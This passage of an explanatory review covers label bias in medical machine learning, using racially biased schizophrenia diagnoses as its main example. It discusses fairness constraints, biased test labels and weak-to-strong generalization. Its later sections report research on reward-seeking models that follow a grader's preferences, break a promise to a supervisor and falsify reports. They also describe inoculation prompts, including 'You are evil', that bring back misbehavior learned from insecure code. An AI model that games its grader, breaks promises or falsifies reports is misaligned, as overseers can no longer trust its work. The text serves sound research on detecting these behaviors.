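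| Score of a perfect model on recorded labels | High-error group | Low-error group |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 18% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The perfect model would fail a requirement of equal true-positive rates but could meet a requirement of nearly equal false-positive rates. A developer therefore has to know the direction of the label errors before choosing a constraint.

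### Reweighting the training data

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, leave the labels alone and change how much each one counts. For demographic parity, their method works as follows:

1. Train a model with every patient weighted equally.
2. Compare its average prediction for each group with its average for everyone.
3. If a group's average is too high, reduce the weight of that group's positive labels and increase the weight of its negative ones.
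4. Retrain the model, and repeat until the averages match.

They prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels if the true labels satisfy the chosen constraint and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, these conditions mean that each patient's true odds of illness equal their odds of a recorded diagnosis multiplied by a constant for the patient's group.

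Errors that follow an error matrix don't fit that pattern. Suppose the features in the schizophrenia example reveal exactly who is ill. An uncorrected model gives patients in the high-error group a score of 90% if they have schizophrenia and 47% if they don't. To lower this group's average from 51.3% to the other group's 22.5%, the developer would weight each of the group's positive labels about 0.24 times as much as a negative one. The scores would become 68% and 17%, compared with 90% and 15% in the low-error group. Reweighting removes most of the excess for patients without the illness, but it creates a 22-point gap between the groups among patients who have it. The shared average of 22.5% is also more than twice the true rate.

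Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on these labels classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.2% after reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. But they had supplied the method with the proportion of images that were really 2s, which was 10%. For schizophrenia, the corresponding figure is the true rate in each group, which researchers dispute.

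The method was also applied to standard datasets without known true labels. In one dataset, on high-crime communities, enforcing demographic parity reduced the measured unfairness from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. Errors were counted against the recorded labels, so some of the apparent new errors could be correct predictions where the recorded label was wrong.

### Demographic parity and the true rates

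Demographic parity can remove errors or create them, depending on how common the illness really is. In the earlier hospital example, the records showed schizophrenia in 20% of one group, correctly, and 40% of the other. Suppose a developer enforces parity by making the model flag 20% of each group. The table covers the four worlds that fit the records. For each, it shows the fewest errors the model could make among 1,000 patients in the second group, assuming the model ranks them perfectly.

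| World | Patients who have schizophrenia | Errors if the model flags 200 | Errors if the model flags 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All error | 200 | 0 | 200 wrongly flagged |
| Some of each | 250 | 50 missed | 150 wrongly flagged |
| No error | 400 | 200 missed | 0 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 300 missed | 100 missed |

Parity causes fewer errors than copying the recorded rate if fewer than 300 of these patients have schizophrenia, and more errors if more than 300 do. A developer who adopts parity to correct overdiagnosis is therefore assuming something about how much of the gap is real.

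If two groups have different true rates of illness, any useful model that meets demographic parity must also have different error rates in the two groups. The share of a group that a model flags is FPR + π(TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates and π is the true share of patients who are ill. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that if π differs between the groups but TPR and FPR do not, the flagged shares can match only if TPR equals FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR flags ill and healthy patients equally often, so it is useless for diagnosis.

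### When equal true-positive rates harm the correctly labeled group

Wang and colleagues warn that a constraint based on biased labels can harm patients whose own labels are correct. Their example adds a group of 100 people with correct labels to the group of 400 described earlier, in which 70% of the truly negative people are labeled positive. Half of each group is truly positive. Everyone has two yes-or-no features. The first determines the true class, and the second is irrelevant. The table compares three rules a model could apply to everyone. It also includes a version with 40% of the negative labels changed, to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the wrong labels.

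| Rule | True-positive rate, clean group | Recorded true-positive rate, mislabeled group (70% / 40% changed) | Recorded errors, both groups (70% / 40% changed) | Accuracy in clean group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the relevant feature | 100% | 59% / 71% | 140 / 80 | 100% |
| Use the irrelevant feature | 50% | 50% / 50% | 250 / 250 | 50% |
| Flag everyone | 100% | 100% / 100% | 110 / 170 | 50% |

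The first rule classifies all 500 people correctly but doesn't meet the constraint. Many people recorded as positive in the mislabeled group are really negative, so when the rule correctly classifies them as negative, it appears to miss positives. Wang and colleagues present the second rule as the best one with equal true-positive rates, but flagging everyone also meets the constraint and produces fewer recorded errors. The second rule and flagging everyone are both only 50% accurate in the clean group.

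With 70% of the negative labels changed, flagging everyone produces the fewest recorded errors even without the constraint, so the constraint doesn't cause that result. With 40% changed, ordinary training would choose the correct rule, but adding the constraint would make the model flag everyone. The model would then wrongly flag half of the clean group because of errors in the other group's labels. If the developer allowed a separate rule for each group, the model could keep the correct rule for the clean group, but it would meet the constraint by flagging everyone in the mislabeled group.

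Wang and colleagues found similar harm with real census data, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They changed 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. Enforcing equal true-positive rates raised the false-positive rate for men from 47% to 84%. It also lowered accuracy from 80% to 73% for men and from 92% to 88% for women.

Their remedy adjusts both the loss and the constraint using estimated error rates for each group. But the formula for the adjusted constraint assumes that, among patients with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the true condition. A useful model would violate that assumption, because it should flag correctly diagnosed patients more often than misdiagnosed ones.

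*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found that methods for equalizing error rates succeeded only by making performance worse for every group. The study measured performance against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labeled as showing no abnormality, only 64% of the labels were right. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients, for whom the models also seemed to perform worst. Errors in the test labels could therefore explain some of the models' apparently worse performance for these patients.

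### Ten patients and two models

As with the London risk calculator, a model tested against the same clinicians' diagnoses is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes. Suppose four of ten patients have schizophrenia and six have an affective disorder (S and A in the table). The clinicians diagnose seven patients correctly and wrongly record schizophrenia in the other three. One model copies the clinicians' habits, and a second has been corrected for them.

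| Patients | True condition | Recorded diagnosis | Copying model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | S | S | S | S |
| 4 | S | S | S | A |
| 5, 6, 7 | A | S | S | A |
| 8, 9 | A | A | A | A |
| 10 | A | A | S | A |
| Matches with recorded diagnosis | | | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Matches with true condition | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A developer who had only the recorded diagnoses would choose the copying model, which diagnoses fewer patients correctly than the clinicians did. Even a perfect model would match only seven of the ten recorded diagnoses.

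Biased test labels can also make a fair model look unfair. If 10% of each group were ill and the recorded diagnoses had the Cincinnati error rates, a perfect model would match 57% of those diagnoses in the high-error group and 86% in the low-error group. The 29-point gap would come from the test labels, but a developer might try to fix it by changing the model.

### Experiments that changed only the test labels

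Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) call this problem the "biased ruler" effect in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. They used breast MRI scans in which both expert radiologists and an automated system had outlined the tumors. They scored the overlap between a model's outlines and each set from 0 to 1, then compared the scores for patients aged 40 or younger with those for the oldest group.

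| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Younger patients | Older patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automated | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Automated | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model, so the test labels alone made the gap 40% larger. Training on the automated outlines widened the real gap by 66%.

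A biased test can shrink the measured gap between groups and still make differences statistically significant. *False Confidence* (2026) scored the same model predictions, outlines of the bones of the neck, against expert labels and machine labels. None of 63 comparisons between groups was statistically significant with expert labels, but 11 were with machine labels, even though the measured gap was smaller. The system that produced the machine labels had learned partly from the same expert labels as the model, so the two made similar outlines. With machine labels, scores varied only about a quarter as much between patients, which made even tiny differences between groups significant.

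Random errors in test labels can distort comparisons between groups too. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) changed up to 30% of the test labels at random while keeping each model fixed. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. In an income-prediction task, making 10% of the labels wrong changed it by at least 20%. The smallest groups were also more sensitive to errors in the training labels, even with methods designed to resist such errors, including DivideMix.

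### Cleaning the training labels or the test labels

A developer who can check only some labels may do better to check those in the test set. In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) compared 37,651 records from a Dublin maternity hospital with a separate list of gestational diabetes cases that the diabetes team had confirmed by laboratory test. The records missed 564 of 3,952 confirmed cases (*b* = 0.14) and wrongly listed the condition in 771 other pregnancies (*a* = 0.02).

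The researchers trained models to predict the diagnosis from information available in early pregnancy. They measured average precision, which summarizes, across different cut-offs, the share of flagged patients who are recorded cases.

| Training labels | Test labels | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | Checked | 0.451 | 0.817 |
| Checked | Checked | 0.450 | 0.817 |
| Checked | Ordinary records | 0.395 | 0.814 |

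Cleaning the training labels made almost no difference, but the same model looked clearly worse when tested on unchecked labels. The earlier formula helps explain why cleaning had so little effect. If the errors depend only on the true condition, a model trained on the ordinary records learns 0.02 + 0.84*q*, which keeps patients in the right order and barely changes their scores. Nearly a fifth of the recorded cases were wrong, so on the unchecked test labels the model lost average precision when it correctly gave those patients low scores.

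Training labels would matter more in the schizophrenia example, where *a* is 0.47 in one group. The Dublin study also didn't compare error rates between ethnic groups. Its "checked" data left out pregnancies on which the two sources disagreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

Germaine and colleagues also found that average precision first fell and then rose as they added false positives to the test labels. It rose because most of the test patients eventually had positive labels, so almost any flagged patient counted as a success. A model that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of positive labels. In the schizophrenia example, such a model would score about 0.51 in the high-error group and 0.23 in the other, so the test would make guessing look better for the patients whom clinicians misdiagnose most often.

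### Reporting a range instead of one number

Without a re-diagnosed test set, a developer can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how the result would change under different assumptions about the labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The test labels record new arrests, so they miss crimes that the police never detect.

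COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Some of its defenders attributed these differences to a higher rate of rearrest among Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues considered the possibility that both groups reoffended equally often, which would mean that another 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. The differences in error rates would then depend on how COMPAS had scored those people, but in most possible cases they would be larger than the recorded ones.

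The same method works for overdiagnosis. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients from each group in the hospital where 40% of one group and 20% of the other have a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia. In both groups, the model flags 85% of the recorded cases and 10% of the other patients, so its error rates, measured against the recorded diagnoses, are equal. For simplicity, assume that the second group's labels are correct and that clinicians missed no cases in the first.

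If 100 of the first group's 400 diagnoses are wrong, 700 of its patients don't have schizophrenia. The model flagged 60 of the 600 patients whom clinicians recorded as not having it. It left only 60 of the 400 diagnosed patients unflagged, so it flagged between 40 and 100 of the 100 who were misdiagnosed. Its true false-positive rate is therefore between 100/700 and 160/700. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of wrong diagnoses.

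| Wrong diagnoses among the 400 | *a* | True rate of schizophrenia | Model's true false-positive rate | Gap from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 0 points |
| 50 | 0.08 | 35% | 9.2–16.9% | −0.8 to 6.9 points |
| 100 | 0.14 | 30% | 14.3–22.9% | 4.3 to 12.9 points |
| 150 | 0.20 | 25% | 20.0–28.0% | 10.0 to 18.0 points |
| 200 | 0.25 | 20% | 25.0–32.5% | 15.0 to 22.5 points |

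The developer can also report how much label error would change the conclusion. If at least 67 of the 400 diagnoses are wrong, or about one in six, the model must have a higher false-positive rate in the first group, even though the ordinary test shows no gap.

These ranges allow for any pattern of mistakes among the recorded cases. A developer can narrow them by making further assumptions, such as that the errors don't depend on the patient's symptoms, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading. Assuming that clinicians missed no cases carries that risk here. The developer should repeat the calculation with several values of *b* and state which values of *a* and *b* come from re-diagnosed patients and which are guesses.

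## Whether a model can do better than the experts who labelled its data

A model can diagnose more patients correctly than the clinicians who labeled its training data and still be just as biased. In the invented hospital described earlier, clinicians nearly always mistook mania with paranoid delusions for schizophrenia in Black men and occasionally misdiagnosed the other patients. The table compares these clinicians with a model that can tell the three kinds of patient apart and diagnoses schizophrenia when its score is above 50%.

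| True condition | Men | Clinicians correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Mania with paranoid delusions | 300 | 15 | 0 |
| Other affective psychosis | 500 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 | 700 |

The model learns from many similar patients, so the clinicians' occasional errors average out and it diagnoses 45 more of those men correctly. It also makes the clinicians' main mistake every time, so it misdiagnoses the 15 men with paranoid mania whom they had diagnosed correctly. If the clinicians' 330 errors had been random, the model could have diagnosed all 1,000 men correctly.

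### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

A model may imitate the clinicians even if it has the information to make the right diagnosis. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. A person watches the predicted camera footage and judges whether the diamond is safe, but a thief might have tampered with the camera. The developers want the system to answer questions about what really happened, so they train it on people's answers.

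Training could produce two kinds of system. A "direct translator" puts the system's internal information into human terms, so it reports the tampering. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it reports that the diamond is safe. They give the same answers whenever the person is right. If the person makes a mistake in the training data, only the human simulator matches the label, so training favors it.

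Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they see several plausible ways to make them very rare. But these mistakes are common in psychiatric records, and a model can greatly reduce its loss by copying them. Suppose a model has enough information to give a man with paranoid mania a 5% chance of schizophrenia, but clinicians in the invented hospital record schizophrenia in 95% of such men. The model's average loss on their labels is 2.85 if it reports 5% and 0.20 if it reports 95%.

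*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for "robustly capable" systems, which choose the best-scoring answer under any change in conditions. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such system predicts the evaluator's judgment instead of reporting its own best guess.

Correct training labels don't guarantee honesty either. If the evaluator would make mistakes on cases outside the training data, a method that selects systems only by their performance in training could still produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgments. So a developer who trained a model on correctly diagnosed textbook cases would not know how it would handle ambiguous ones. But no real model is robustly capable in this strict sense, and the proofs assume that the system and its developers describe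 the world with the same variables, so experiments are needed to find out how much real models copy their teachers.

### Strong models with weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiments, using language models from the GPT-4 family:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels (that is, gave an already trained model further training) and had it label new examples.
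2. They fine-tuned a much larger model on the small model's labels, including its mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

The researchers then calculated how much the student had narrowed the gap between its teacher, the small model, and a student trained on correct labels. In a version with photographs, the teacher classified 56.6% correctly, its student 64.2%, and the student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The teacher's student had therefore closed (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%, of the gap.

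On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was as weak as GPT-2. When models learned to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the teacher's label disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

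The models are now old, but the researchers also varied the kind of errors the teachers made, which is more relevant to biased diagnoses. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the first teacher's labels. The student removed most of the random errors and was about as accurate as the original teacher. Clinicians make both occasional and habitual mistakes, so their diagnoses probably resemble this mixture.

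In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to each question. The average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. A psychiatric note that says "likely schizophrenia" similarly makes it easier for a model to copy the clinician. Developers should therefore remove such statements before training, though other wording in the note may still reveal the clinician's opinion.

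More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. But the teachers were small language models, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which could make human mistakes easier to copy.

### Later work on systematic errors

Mathematical work since then supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it approximates the teacher's average prediction. Averaging removes errors that vary by chance, but not errors that every version of the teacher makes. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, a simple kind of model. The student can filter out the teacher's random variation,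 but it is still limited by what the teacher cannot represent.

More training can make a student copy more of its teacher's errors. In the 2023 experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then became less accurate as they learned those errors, even before they had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long. But a developer needs some correct labels to find the best time to stop.

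A developer may also have to choose which experts' diagnoses to train a model on. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the best choice depends on which of the experts' errors the model can represent, so the most accurate experts may not be the best ones to learn from. Suppose one team of clinicians is right about 80% of patients and always misdiagnoses the same kind of patient, while another is right about 70% and makes errors at random. With enough records, a model trained on the first team's diagnoses would stay near 80%, while one trained on the second team's could approach 100%.

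Differences between groups of patients can also reduce the student's advantage. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied teachers and students whose data could contain different shares of a minority group. In their mathematical model, a student with enough data always beat the teacher if the shares were equal. If the shares differed, the student could fail to beat the teacher however much data it had, and its advantage tended to shrink as the difference grew.

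Liu and colleagues improved results on image tasks by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident. This may not work for biased diagnoses. In their mathematical model, the teacher's training labels contained only random errors. In the invented hospital, the student would be most confident about the men with paranoid mania, so retraining would strengthen the error.

### Models that follow their grader

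Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model gives answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic test. The model might learn the task itself or learn to work out which answers the grader will score highly, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

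Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the company's leaders preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The model counted as reward-seeking if each copy wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred.

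The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, company leaders or European law. When the conflict was between two of those other authorities, the results changed much less during training.

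They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

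The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. But all the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways.

Højmark and colleagues did not test medical models, so any application to diagnosis is inference. If a grader scored a model's diagnoses against hospital records, the model would score higher by repeating the clinicians' errors. A reward-seeking model might repeat them more widely than a model that had only learned them from examples. If it had learned from other text that clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black men, it could use that information to match clinicians' likely diagnoses for kinds of patient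 it had never seen in training.

### Training without human labels

If human labels teach a model to imitate people, a developer could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tune a model on labels it generates itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together:

1. Give a few examples, such as eight, random labels.
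2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely in view of the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to a math problem both labeled correct.
4. Score the whole set. The score is higher when the model can predict each label from all the others, and lower when labels contradict each other.
5. Keep the new label if the score rises. If it falls, usually reject the label, but sometimes keep it so that the search doesn't get stuck.

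The program repeats steps 2 to 5, sometimes returning to examples it has already labeled. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on the resulting labels with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging whether answers are true | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
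| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People guessed the blog authors' gender correctly only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that the model would not have learned well from human labels. In the third task, the test's correct answers were majority votes among four people, so a model that repeated a bias they shared would have been marked correct.

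The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a related condition for success: the model's existing expectations must be close to the process that produced the real data.

That condition is doubtful when diagnoses are racially biased. The text used to pretrain language models may include case reports by clinicians who overdiagnosed schizophrenia. Labels that follow those clinicians' habits could then fit together better than the correct ones. Suppose the model could predict each label with 90% probability if the labels followed clinicians' habits, and with 80% probability if they were correct. For 1,000 patients, the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about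 −105 for the biased labels and −223 for the correct ones. The search would select the biased labels, provided neither set contained contradictions.

A developer could require the model to give the same label to two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's stated race. This might reduce the effect of stating race, but the model could still give both versions the same wrong diagnosis, and it could still infer race from other details in the notes.

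Nobody appears to have tried the method on racial bias in diagnosis, but related tests give reason for caution. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods for eliciting models' knowledge when people can't supply reliable labels. All of them did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to the truth. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but did not solve the problem. The paper also warns that a developer without correct labels might never notice the failure.

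### Naming the flaw in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed labels but adds an instruction during training to reproduce the flaw. For biased diagnoses, the instruction might be "Diagnose as a clinician who overlooks mood symptoms in Black men." The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model, in the hope that the model has learned to make the error only when told to.

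*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) explains why this might work. Training pushes the model towards the amount of bias in the labels. If the instruction already produces nearly that much, the model has little left to learn. Suppose a pretrained model diagnoses schizophrenia in 30% of men with paranoid mania, and the clinicians did so in 95%. Ordinary training would move the model's rate towards 95%. If the instruction raised the rate to 90%, training would add only 5 points. If half of that increase remained after the developer removed the instruction, the model would diagnose schizophrenia in 32.5% of these men.

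By the same reasoning, instructions that produce the flaw more strongly before training should suppress it better afterwards, and Wichers and colleagues report that they do. A developer can therefore compare instructions before training, with little compute. But if little of what the model learns carries over once the instruction is gone, it will also gain less skill at recognizing real schizophrenia.

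The flaw can also return under some prompts. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" rarely behaved badly by default. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behavior back, and prompts about writing code, even one that asked for secure code, did so to some degree. By analogy, a model trained this way on biased diagnoses might behave well in ordinary tests but become biased again when a hospital's prompt mentions psychiatrists or race.

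*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its inoculation prompts were often too weak to produce the unwanted behavior, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten variations of one prompt and chose the best, which told the model to play a villainous adviser. Models might also refuse an openly racist instruction about diagnosis.

A developer also has to know what the flaw is. Instructing the model that clinicians' bias explains the whole racial gap would make it less likely to learn any part of the gap that reflects a real difference in illness. Methods that use estimated error rates carry the same risk of overcorrection.

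### A bias from before the labels

Even if inoculation worked perfectly in the example above, the model would still diagnose schizophrenia in 30% of men with paranoid mania, because that error came from pretraining. Inoculation limits the bias that new labels add, but it has no obvious way to remove bias the model already had. Internal coherence maximization avoids the new labels, but it relies on the pretrained model's expectations and could make the model's decisions more consistently biased. Both conclusions are inferences from how the methods work.

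The bias from pretraining may also differ from the bias in the labels, as the eating-disorder vignettes suggest, so a developer has to measure the pretrained model's bias before choosing a method.

Researchers could test both methods with invented cases. They would write pairs describing psychotic bipolar disorder that differed only in the patient's race, add cases of schizophrenia, and record how a pretrained model diagnosed them all. They would then create biased labels, for example by changing the diagnosis from bipolar disorder to schizophrenia in 47% of the bipolar cases involving Black men and 15% of those involving other patients. One copy of the model would be trained on these labels normally, another would be trained on them with an inoculation prompt, and a third would be trained on its own labels.

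If the inoculated copy showed the same racial gap as the pretrained model, inoculation would have blocked the new bias but left the old one. If the third copy showed a larger gap than the pretrained model, its own labels would have strengthened the old bias. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with prompts like those hospitals use, in case these brought back a suppressed bias. Since they would have written the cases, they would know each patient's correct diagnosis and would not have to settle how common schizophrenia really is in each group.
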